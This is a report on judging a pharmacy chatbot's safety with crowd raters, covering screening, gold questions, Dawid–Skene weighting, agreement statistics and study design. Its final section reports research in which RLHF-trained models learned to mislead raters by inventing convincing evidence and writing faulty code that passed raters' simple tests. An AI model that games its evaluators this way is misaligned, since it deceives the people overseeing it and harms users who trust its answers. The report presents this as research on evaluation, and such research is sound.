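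Some judgements have no reference answer. Whether Tilia's reply was too curt, for example, is partly a matter of taste. Chai, Sun and Zhang (2025) explain in *Quality control in open-ended crowdsourcing* that standard controls assume a limited set of possible answers, one of which is true, and that neither assumption holds for open-ended tasks. A supplier can still use gold questions for obvious cases, such as a reply that insults the customer, but passing them shows only that a rater can handle obvious cases.

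*Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* describes a method that scores workers on written answers without needing reference answers. It treats their texts as votes and repeatedly adjusts how much each worker's vote counts. The method requires every question to have one correct answer, however people phrase it, so it could score raters who explain whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but not raters who explain whether a reply was rude.

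Raters may also learn to recognise gold questions, especially if the supplier reuses them or they look tidier than real customers' questions. A guesser who recognises five of the ten needs only three of the other five to pass, and so passes half the time instead of 5.5% of the time. Bonuses for good gold scores give raters more reason to learn to spot them. Some raters also consult an AI, so a pass may reflect the AI's ability rather than the rater's. These raters will do well on gold questions that the AI gets right, but will miss Tilia's mistakes wherever the AI makes the same ones.

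### Timing, second review and removal

A rater who judges a 120-word answer after four seconds can't have read it properly, but slow work is harder to interpret. Cuskley and Sulik point out that someone who takes two hours may have been half watching television, or may have opened the page, gone away, and later answered with care. They prefer more detailed records, such as the time between clicks and whether the participant left the browser window. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a study of individual decision-making, used filters of this kind alongside attention checks and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots.

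In a second review, another rater or an expert checks the work. This can catch an attentive rater's honest mistakes if the reviewer knows more than the rater or at least judges independently. In a Guardian report that Casilli republished, a worker who rates Google's models says that two raters who disagreed would hold a consensus meeting, where in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other". The two matching ratings recorded after such a meeting reflect only one person's opinion.

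Removing raters is the last resort, but it can happen on a large scale. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports that CloudResearch assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them. Klie and colleagues recommend having other raters redo a removed rater's items, and still paying the removed rater unless there is compelling evidence of fraud.

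The number removed depends heavily on who counts as having taken part. In a widely cited 2022 study, Webb and Tangney reported that only 14 of their 529 Mechanical Turk participants were valid. Cuskley and Sulik reviewed the exclusions and found that 329 of the 529 never did the task, because they were ineligible or failed a quiz about the consent form. Of the 156 people who reached the attention checks, 16 failed, about 10%, which is fewer than in many laboratory studies. The task was also long, at up to 50 minutes, and paid roughly $6. To interpret a supplier's removal rate, the pharmacy chain would need to know how many people left at each stage and why.

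### Recruiting in two stages

A client can identify good raters before a test instead of removing bad ones afterwards. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and found that data quality was high on some platforms but not on others. They propose recruiting broadly for a first study, checking everyone's work, and inviting only those who did well to the main study.

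If everyone who passed the chain's first test takes ten new gold questions under the same rules, guessers fall from 1.4% of those admitted to less than 0.1%, but about 14% of the good raters fail one test or the other. Cuskley and Sulik say that in their experience, adding a second stage to a commercial screening service cut unusable responses about tenfold. This is their estimate from practice, not the result of a controlled comparison.

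The tenfold figure may also be too high for applicants who cheat the same way each time. A guesser has to be lucky twice, but someone who asks a chatbot will pass both tests. An account can also change hands between the stages. Applicants may lie about whether they qualify, and an advertisement for people who take warfarin will attract some who falsely claim to. Ng (2025), reviewing ways to deter fraud in online research, therefore recommends concealing the eligibility criteria as well as screening in two stages.

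The checks in the first stage determine what the second stage selects for. Celebi and colleagues' dashboard, *data quality hub*, lists the checks they used. Participants have to choose the leftmost and rightmost options when told to, and type four numbers that appear in a short video. Software records whether they typed or pasted their written answer, whether the typical gap between keystrokes was longer than 75 milliseconds, and whether their internet address was in the right country. These checks are meant to establish that each response came from a single attentive human. None tests subject knowledge, so the pharmacy chain would have to add questions about medicines.

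### Weighting raters with the Dawid–Skene method

Even after screening, some raters are better than others, but a majority vote counts them all equally. Suppose three people judge one of Tilia's answers. Rater A, who is right 90% of the time, says it is unsafe. Raters B and C, who are each right 60% of the time, say it is safe. "Safe" wins the vote by two to one.

If the answer is unsafe, the chance of getting these three ratings is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is safe, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The ratings are four times as likely if the answer is unsafe. If safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, the answer is 80% likely to be unsafe, even though two of the three raters called it safe. In this calculation, it would take six raters like B and C to outweigh one like A.

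The estimate depends heavily on how common unsafe answers are overall. If only 6% of Tilia's answers are unsafe, the same three ratings make this one about 20% likely to be unsafe. That is still a good reason to show the answer to a pharmacist, but a majority vote would not prompt anyone to do so.

All this requires knowing how accurate each rater is. Gold questions can provide estimates, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to manage without them. Their setting was patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may not be available. Applied to Tilia, the method works like this:

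1. Start with a rough probability that each answer is unsafe, such as the share of its raters who said so.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct. Estimate how common unsafe answers are, how often each rater says "unsafe" about unsafe answers, and how often each says it about safe ones.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is unsafe, as in the example with A, B and C.
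4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In symbols, step 3 is

P(c | ratings) ∝ p(c) × e₁(k₁ | c) × e₂(k₂ | c) × e₃(k₃ | c)

Here c is a possible true answer, p(c) is how common it is, and e₁(k₁ | c) is the chance that the first rater answers k₁ when the true answer is c. Multiplying the chances assumes that, for a given true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

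Raters' accuracy can be measured without knowing any correct answers, by comparing how often they agree with each other. Accurate raters agree with others more often because they more often give the correct answer, which the others also tend to give. Suppose each item has two possible answers, rater A is right 90% of the time, raters B and C are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A then agrees with B 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and equally often with C, while B and C agree with each other only 52% of the time.

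With safe and unsafe answers equally common, and each rater equally accurate on both, a short formula recovers A's accuracy, a, from these figures. For each pair of raters, let s be twice their rate of agreement minus one. Then

(2a − 1)² = s(AB) × s(AC) / s(BC) = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

This gives 2a − 1 = 0.8, so a = 90%. The equation has another solution, in which A is right 10% of the time and everyone's answers mean the opposite, so the analyst also has to assume that raters mostly do better than chance.

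Dawid–Skene is most useful when raters make one kind of mistake more than another. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three raters per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, while majority voting and a system that gave each rater a single weight both recovered 79.4%. However, each simulated rater erred at a fixed personal rate, as Dawid–Skene assumes.

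Dawid–Skene is less suited to scores from 1 to 7 because it treats each score as a separate class and assumes that one of them is true. *AGORA* (2026), which compares ways to combine the scores of AI judges, notes that this assumption is wrong if quality is a matter of degree.

### When raters share a mistake

Suppose B and C both mistake kindness for safety. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now tend to misjudge the same answers, so they agree with each other 90% of the time. A still agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The formula now puts A's accuracy at 59% and that of B and C at 95%. Dawid–Skene would produce the same estimates, however many items the three had rated.

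When A says "unsafe" and both others say "safe", the method puts the chance that the answer is unsafe below half a percent, given even odds beforehand. The real chance in this example is 85%. A simple majority vote would also have called the answer safe, but it would not have made that verdict look nearly certain.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove more generally that if reviewers share a persistent bias, methods that treat their judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Asking another reviewer with the same bias to confirm the label may add no information. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with AI models. Dawid–Skene can count the models' agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true, and so underestimate how often they agree on false claims.

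When reviewers agree, Yang and colleagues' own system considers both that the label may be right and that a shared bias may be supporting a wrong one. It then accepts the label, asks for another check, gets a new label or sends the item to an arbitrator. When shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this lowered the expected cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with a version that tracked the label and the bias separately. The gain is modest, and the proof that the system chooses optimally assumes that its user already knows how the bias affects reviewers. For Tilia, that knowledge would have to come from outside the crowd, for example from pharmacists checking a sample of the kindly worded answers that every rater passed.

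### What dataset makers report doing

Klie and colleagues examined papers that introduced text datasets, published up to November 2022 and mostly since 2018. Of the 298 papers whose data people had labelled or written, 26% reported filtering workers by their records, 18% reported a qualification test and 18% reported some training. Removing workers was reported in 13%, control questions (which include gold questions) in 9%, and filtering by time in 3%.

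Among papers in which several people labelled each item, 34% reported combining the labels by majority vote and 1% by a statistical method such as Dawid–Skene. Another 46% did not clearly report how they combined the labels. One team tried a statistical method and found that a majority vote worked better for its data.

These figures cover only what papers mention, so the true rates are probably higher. But the sample favoured popular datasets from leading conferences, which Klie and colleagues expect to be better than average, and they still judged the quality control in about 30% of the papers to be subpar. The figures describe academic work done before most of today's chatbots existed. They are a reason for the pharmacy chain to ask which controls its supplier used, but they can't show what commercial suppliers do now.

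### Pay, time limits and unclear scoring

Attentive, capable raters may still do poor work if the job doesn't give them enough time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. In the survey, 87% said they regularly get tasks for which they haven't had adequate training. Many work to an estimated time per task, and more than half of these workers said the estimate is often too short for accurate work. Median pay was $15 an hour, and 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, mostly unpaid. Workers in that position have good reason to accept any task they are offered, including those they don't understand.

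The Guardian heard from ten current and former raters of Google's models. One said she had 15 minutes per task, down from 30, to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Rebecca Jackson-Artis said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity and later to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert on the subject. Under a rule from December 2024, raters of Google's Gemini could no longer skip items outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest, but the notes protect the result only if an analyst acts on them.

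Raters also said that their guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. A change in guidelines can distort comparisons between earlier and later ratings even if every rater follows the rules. Under guidelines from April 2025, a model did not commit a safety violation by repeating hate speech that the user had typed first. After a change like that, raters would record fewer violations even if the model behaved the same. Google told the Guardian that its policies on hate speech had not changed, and that ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work.

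All of this is testimony from people who know the work well, but both organisations behind the survey are campaigning for better working conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Neither source measured how many ratings were wrong.

Cuskley and Sulik cite studies in which people sped up, wrote shorter answers and grew more careless towards the end of long questionnaires. Klie and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement between raters, though raters who agree can still be wrong. Low pay frustrates workers and discourages some from taking a job, but Cuskley and Sulik call its relationship with data quality "complex and evolving".

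None of these findings shows how many more dangerous answers raters miss when they have 15 minutes instead of 30. A supplier could measure this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning raters to either time limit and comparing their errors on the same gold questions.

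## Agreement between raters and how many raters a result needs

If the pharmacy chain repeated its test next month with 60 other people in Poland, the share of Tilia's answers that raters judged safe would probably not be exactly 94% again. Reliability, the third premise of the chain's argument, is about how much the figure would change. The chain can use its figure if different raters would have produced 93%, but if they could just as easily have produced 80%, the figure mostly reflects whom the chain happened to hire.

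Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because they may share a mistake. Disagreement is more informative about accuracy, because when raters contradict each other about a fact, at least one of them is wrong.

Repeating a whole test is expensive, so researchers usually estimate reliability from a single test by giving the same items to several raters and measuring how well they agree.

### Agreement that luck would produce

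Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers from Tilia. Each calls 90 of them safe, and they agree on 84:

| | Second rater: safe | Second rater: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: safe | 82 | 8 |
| First rater: unsafe | 8 | 2 |

Agreement of 84% sounds good. But two people who read nothing and marked 90 answers safe at random would agree on about 82, because nearly everything they marked would be "safe". Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of chance-corrected agreement, compares the raters with those two people:

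κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. For these raters pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative score.

The low score is fair. Between them, the two raters objected to 18 answers, but they both objected to only 2 of those. The chain is paying to find unsafe answers, and these raters hardly agree on which answers are unsafe.

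Kappa also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe answers. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 82% of items whatever the mix, but their kappa is 0.64 if half of the answers are unsafe and only 0.29 if 6% are. So a low kappa on a chatbot that is usually safe doesn't prove that the raters are poor, and a supplier could raise its kappa by adding blatantly bad answers to the test. The chain should ask for the full table as well as the kappa.

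Agreement sometimes stays high after correcting for chance. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, three people checked the agents' work against explicit pass/fail criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time. About 70% of the checks were passes, so chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.996.

### Scores and strict raters

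Cohen's kappa in its basic form suits two raters who choose between categories. It treats a 6 and a 7 on a seven-point scale as a plain disagreement, no better than a 1 and a 7. Krippendorff's alpha allows for the size of the gap, and it also works with any number of raters and when some of them skipped some items. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between raters on the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the scores among the items. The analyst chooses how much each gap counts.

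The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. Scores vary partly because some items are better than others and partly because raters differ or slip. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the items:

ICC = σ²(items) / (σ²(items) + σ²(error))

The symbol σ² stands for variance, a measure of spread. If several raters score each item and the analyst averages their scores, some of their errors cancel out, so the error term is divided by the number of raters.

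*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) reports variances for trained raters' scores of how appropriate language learners' replies were. The variance between replies was 0.871 and the error variance was 0.391, so one rater's scores had a reliability of 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69. Averaging three raters' scores reduces the error variance to 0.130 and raises the reliability to 0.87.

Those figures leave out a further 0.145 of variance that came from some raters being stricter than others. Whether to count it depends on the purpose. Suppose one rater gives three versions of Tilia scores of 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 5, 6 and 7. The raters disagree on every version's score but agree on which version is best, which is enough for choosing one. If the chain has to show that a version scores at least 5, the result can depend on which rater it asked, so strictness has to count as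 error. Counting it lowers the language raters' reliability to 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for three.

### Film recommendations and freelance work

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, measured how well crowd workers agree when they rate other people's conversations. They recruited 124 people on Prolific to read dialogues in which one person recommended films to another. The raters imagined being the person looking for a film and scored 18 qualities, such as accuracy, trust and rapport, from 1 to 5. After removing seven people who failed checks or worked implausibly fast, the researchers had about five ratings for each of 200 dialogues.

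In Müller and colleagues' simplest model, the ICC for a single rater was 0.00 on 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute the zeros to differences in raters' strictness and warn against concluding that one person's score carried no information about the dialogue. Their second model estimates each rater's strictness separately. In that model, the reliability of a single rater ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. For the average of about five raters, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.69.

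Strictness probably doesn't explain the first model's zeros, though. The second model estimates strictness separately, but the reliability formula then adds it back in as error. Since the raters got their dialogues at random, the two models should give similar results. Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts strictness as disagreement, was between 0.14 and 0.28, close to the second model's results rather than to zero. The zeros may come from a fault in how the software fitted the first model.

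The higher figures are still low. By the guideline that Müller and colleagues use, reliability below 0.50 is poor and above 0.75 is good. If a single rater's reliability is 0.30, averaging the ratings of 7 raters brings it to 0.75. For humanness, where a single rater's reliability is 0.12, reaching 0.75 takes 22 raters. The conversations were all about films and took place between two people, which the researchers used as a stand-in for chatbots.

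Agreement between raters appears far higher in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. Three trained evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. They agreed 94.4% of the time, which the paper describes as high reliability.

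But only 2.5% of the best agent's projects passed. If two evaluators each passed 2.5% of the work at random, they would agree 95.1% of the time. The pass rates are majority verdicts, so individual evaluators may have passed more. If each passed 3%, the observed agreement of 94.4% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.04; if each passed 5%, about 0.41. The observed agreement is therefore good evidence that nearly all of the work failed, but weak evidence that evaluators could agree on which few projects deserved to pass.

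Evaluators also compared pairs of AI results and said which was closer to acceptable, or that neither was. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.36. One evaluator preferred the first result and another the second only 5.9% of the time. Experts who compared pieces of professional work for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, agreed 71% of the time.

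AI agents have since improved, and the best pass rate had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows the new pass rates beside the old agreement rate of 94.4%. If evaluators still agreed that often at the higher pass rate, kappa would be an impressive 0.79 or so. But Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

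### What the question does to agreement

Part of the gap between 94.4% and 0.30 arises because the first figure is raw agreement and the second corrects for chance agreement. The two groups of raters also had very different tasks.

The freelance evaluators could compare each project with a professional's finished work, and they all judged from the point of view of the same imaginary client. They made one decision per project, which was often easy because some agents delivered corrupt files, or an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. The film raters had no example of a good conversation to compare with. Each had to guess how a stranger had felt and then decide whether the rapport deserved a 3 or a 4, so two raters with the same impression of a conversation could still choose different numbers.

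Raters agree much more when they share criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders used different rubrics, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores for the same work fell within ten percentage points of each other. One case received scores ranging from 0% to 100%. The *MKA* raters almost never disagreed, and they all checked the same narrow criteria.

The pharmacy chain could therefore increase agreement by replacing "Is this answer safe?" with "Does this answer tell a customer on warfarin to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen?" That would improve this item, but narrower questions can miss important faults. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics and often found them insufficient, because work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, so they chose the broader question about the client.

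### Disagreement as error and as information

On one view, every item has a right answer and disagreement is error, so the analyst should average the ratings or give more weight to the better raters. Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method both assume this. On the other view, people really do differ about what is rude, threatening or offensive, and an average hides this. If 30% of customers find one of Tilia's replies demeaning, that 30% is the finding, and it is lost when a majority vote records the reply as "acceptable".

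*DICES Dataset* (2023) follows the second view. It introduced a collection of chatbot conversations that a large, deliberately varied group of people rated for safety. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that DICES treats the raters' differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias. In one part, DICES-350, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. Another part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, averaging about 72 ratings per question.

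The wording also supports the second view. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces a question from DICES-990 that asks whether raters "perceive" the chatbot's last response to be unsafe for any reason, including violence, bad advice, stereotypes and false claims. In one example, the chatbot tells a user that they don't have to talk to it. A rater can hardly be wrong about their own perception. But two raters may also disagree because one was thinking about false claims and the other about hurt feelings, even if both were careful and have the same values.

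Even with 123 raters, counting votes can't show whether people firmly disagree or are each unsure. If 60% call a reply unsafe, it may be that 60% of people firmly believe it is, or that everybody is unsure and each person has a 60% chance of clicking "unsafe" on any given day. Both would give roughly the same split.

Asking the same people again a few weeks later would separate the two cases. If they hold firm opinions, nearly all of them will repeat their first answer. If they are all guessing with the same 60/40 odds, only 52% will (0.6² + 0.4²). Real results would probably fall in between. The delay matters because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

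If a second round of rating is too expensive, researchers can follow each rater across many items. A slip on one item shouldn't predict what a rater does on the next, but a lasting difference between raters should show up repeatedly. The DICES-350 dataset is unusually good for this because every rater rated every item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used it in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* to calculate how many ratings it takes to tell a good AI model from a slightly worse one. On one measure, 25,000 ratings were enough when they drew new raters for each conversation, which averaged out personal habits, but even 50,000 were not enough when they kept the same raters across all the conversations.

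At least some of the disagreement in DICES comes from lasting differences between raters, because keeping the same raters would have made no difference if they had disagreed only through independent slips. Some of this disagreement may still be worth discarding, since a rater who clicks "safe" on everything without reading is also consistent. Gold questions can help identify such raters. Disagreement is more likely to reflect real opinions if it concentrates on particular subjects, if raters can give reasons for it, or if it follows differences in age or country.

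Raters can answer a question of fact consistently and still be wrong. If some raters say every time that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, their votes shouldn't count as a minority opinion. The chain should therefore separate questions of fact from questions of opinion before it recruits anyone. It can look for the right answer on drug interactions, with a pharmacist's help, and report the full range of opinion on whether Tilia is rude.

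### More items or more raters per item

The total number of ratings is the number of items, N, multiplied by the number of raters per item, K. With 900 ratings, the chain could have one person judge each of 900 answers, or ten people judge each of 90.

To estimate Tilia's average score, it should choose the 900 answers. If every rater does an equal share of the work, the uncertainty in the average is approximately

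variance of the average = σ²(items) / N + σ²(raters) / R + σ²(error) / (N × K)

where R is the number of different people who took part, and σ²(raters) measures how much they differ in strictness. The last term depends only on the total number of ratings, so dividing them up differently doesn't change it. The first term shrinks only if the test includes more items. Suppose that the variance is 1 between items and 2 for error, and that there are enough raters to ignore the middle term. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance of the average, is then 0.06 points with 900 answers and 0.12 with 90. Psychologists call this kind of planning a decision study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes it as choosing how many raters, items and occasions a study can afford.

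Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion from real ratings. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of translation systems, and used nearly 140,000 ratings to simulate smaller studies. For the same money, studies with one rater per document ranked the systems more consistently than studies with two raters and half as many documents. Having the same person rate every system's translation of a given document helped even more, roughly doubling the consistency of the rankings for English to German. However, they studied only rankings, and caution that their advice may not suit non-expert raters.

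Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, gave nearly the opposite advice. They simulated ratings that resembled seven real datasets, then simulated one AI model that answered exactly as the human raters would and another that was slightly worse. They asked how many items and ratings it takes to show that the first model is better, by the common standard that so large a gap would appear less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. For many measures, 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough. With a fixed budget, it could be better to collect as many as 100 per item. The simulations also included several responses per item from each model, because AI models can answer the same question differently each time.

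The two studies give different advice because their tasks differ. Riley and colleagues averaged scores over whole sets of documents, so one translator's odd view of one document mattered little. Homan and colleagues compared the models with people item by item. If only three people rated an item, their average can be far from what most people think, and a good model will look wrong when it disagrees with that average. A crowd test that asks people to score Tilia's answers is more like the translation study. Homan and colleagues' work applies more directly if the chain uses human ratings as reference answers, for example to check an AI judge.

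*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that the best split between items and raters per item depends on what the analyst calculates. The study simulated datasets in which raters choose between categories. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items generally help for checking whether a model matches the majority, and more raters help for capturing the range of opinion. They say that one, three or five raters per item are often too few.

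A result from training AI models suggests that fewer raters can be enough. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), models learned to predict the spread of opinion in DICES-990, and three raters per item gave 90% of the available improvement on one measure. But a model in training can learn from patterns across hundreds of conversations, even if the ratings of each one are rough.

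### When the same people rate many items

These earlier simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, a rater usually works through a batch of items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. The study by Pandita, Welty and colleagues, from May 2026, takes this into account. Besides DICES, they used about 108,000 social media comments that raters had judged for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. Their method works like this:

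1. Draw items and raters at random from the real data. Their ratings serve as the human reference.
2. Draw more raters for the same items. Their ratings stand in for a model that answers just as people do.
3. Draw a third set in the same way, but replace 30% of the ratings at random. This is the worse model.
4. Check which model is closer to the human reference, and repeat 1,000 times.
5. Compare the gaps with those that appear when the two models' answers are mixed together.

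For the toxicity comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to show a significant difference in accuracy (agreement with the most common human answer) when the researchers ignored the batches. Once they modelled the batches, they needed 2,500. When they replaced only 20% of the ratings, the number needed rose from 1,000 to 5,000.

The fivefold increase is approximate. The researchers tested only certain budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anything from about two to ten times. Also, a model with 30% of its answers randomly replaced is much worse than the original. Two versions of Tilia would probably differ less in quality, so telling them apart would take more ratings.

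The extra 2,000 ratings cover more comments, with no increase in raters per comment. For accuracy on the toxicity data, the successful design with the fewest ratings had one rater per comment both before and after the change. On DICES, it had 40 raters per conversation and 5,000 total ratings. Part of this difference may come from the data. The toxicity dataset has only about five ratings per comment, so drawing 40 repeats the same few opinions. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results became more like those from the toxicity data.

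If the pharmacy chain buys 300 ratings, it gets less information when fewer people do the rating, though the supplier could truthfully report "300 ratings" either way. Suppose two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 because some people are stricter than others. If each person rates m items, the 300 ratings are worth about 300 / (1 + 0.1 × (m − 1)) independent ones. That is about 281 if the ratings are spread over all 180 raters, 103 if 15 people rate 20 answers each, and only 28 if three people rate all 100 answers.

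Very small batches also make raters hard to check. A supplier can't judge a rater's competence from two answers, and answering ten gold questions would take longer than the job itself. Moderate batches, with many different raters and enough gold questions in each, are a sensible compromise.

### Whether three to five raters are enough

The usual three to five raters per item can be plenty or far too few. The table assumes that raters work independently. The middle column covers a factual question that each rater gets right 80% of the time, and the last column covers a reply that 20% of customers would consider offensive.

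| Raters per item | Chance that the majority is right about a fact | Chance that no rater objects to the offensive reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 51% |
| 5 | 94% | 33% |
| 11 | 99% | 9% |

Five raters are fairly good at settling a question of fact, as long as they don't share the same mistake. But if a reply offends one customer in five, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the five raters will object to it. Even if one does, five votes give a poor estimate of the share of customers who would agree. It takes 14 raters to have a 95% chance of at least one objection, and many more to estimate the percentage well.

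For Tilia's overall score, three raters per answer may be more than the chain needs. It would usually learn more by testing three times as many answers with one rater each. It could then have 40 people rate the same 30 answers, including those most likely to divide opinion. These 1,200 ratings would show how much the raters disagree and whether the same people keep disagreeing. The chain could use those figures to decide how many raters the other answers need.

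## Whether ratings measure safety, accuracy or only preference

Suppose all 60 Polish raters prefer the warm reply, which tells a customer on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine if she takes it with food. The raters are real people who read carefully, and another 60 would choose the same way, so the result is highly reliable. But it doesn't show that the reply is safe, and a pharmacist would reject the reply at once. The result lacks validity, the fourth premise of the chain's argument, because the ratings measure friendliness, confidence or whatever else won the raters over.

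Whether a rating is valid depends on what the chain uses it for. The same 60 choices are good evidence about which reply customers will like, which the chain may also want to know. It would be a mistake to report them as safety results.

### Questions that raters can settle

Whose ratings are valid also depends on whether the question is one of opinion or fact. Ordinary users are the authority on whether a reply confused them, offended them or made them trust the chatbot. For such questions, the raters have to resemble the customers, but nobody needs to check their answers for factual accuracy.

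Whether medical advice is correct depends on pharmacology, whether a reply meets a legal requirement depends on the law, and whether a chatbot's code is secure depends on what an attacker could do with it. Users' opinions can't settle these questions. A rater's judgement is evidence about them only if the rater knows the answer or has the time and skill to find it.

Many words on rating forms can refer to either the rater's impression of a chatbot or its actual quality. "Trustworthy" can mean that the rater trusted the chatbot or that it deserved trust, and "safe" can mean that nothing in the reply alarmed the rater or that following it would do no harm. Asking about safety separately may not help if raters see nothing to judge. In HUMAINE, a study in which members of the public compared chatbots, 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties.

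### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether the tone of a text affects how many errors people notice in it. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to use simpler or more complex language. Raters from Prolific then marked the errors in 1,500 of these texts, and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves, as a stand-in for expert checks.

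| Style of the text | Factual errors according to raters | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters put the three styles in the reverse order. Even if every error they marked was real, they found at most 57% of the errors in the cautious texts and 9% of those in the authoritative ones. A company that relied on their ratings would have picked the style with the most errors.

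The researchers were checking material for their own hypothesis, and 300 texts across five styles give only rough percentages. The rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly due to chance, or to the cautious texts tending to be shorter and make fewer claims. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to explain that way.

The usual quality controls would not have revealed the problem. Earlier in the study, Hosking and colleagues planted replies that belonged to a different request. Raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all the raters were paying attention. They also agreed fairly well about factual errors, with a chance-corrected score of 0.64.

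That earlier part also compared the errors marked in 900 texts with overall scores from 1 to 5 given by a separate group of raters. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a good average score can hide many of them. Asking about each property separately is better, but raters don't always judge them independently. They marked more factual errors in the planted replies, whose facts were no worse than usual, probably because they had already decided those replies were bad.

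### Chatbots trained to win approval

Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If raters give confident mistakes high ratings, this training could produce more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Raters earned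 more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

After training, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, although the outputs were hardly any more correct. Wen and colleagues found that, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of outputs that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Raters spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs, so less effort doesn't explain the rise. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, and its faulty programs passed the simple tests that raters tended to write.

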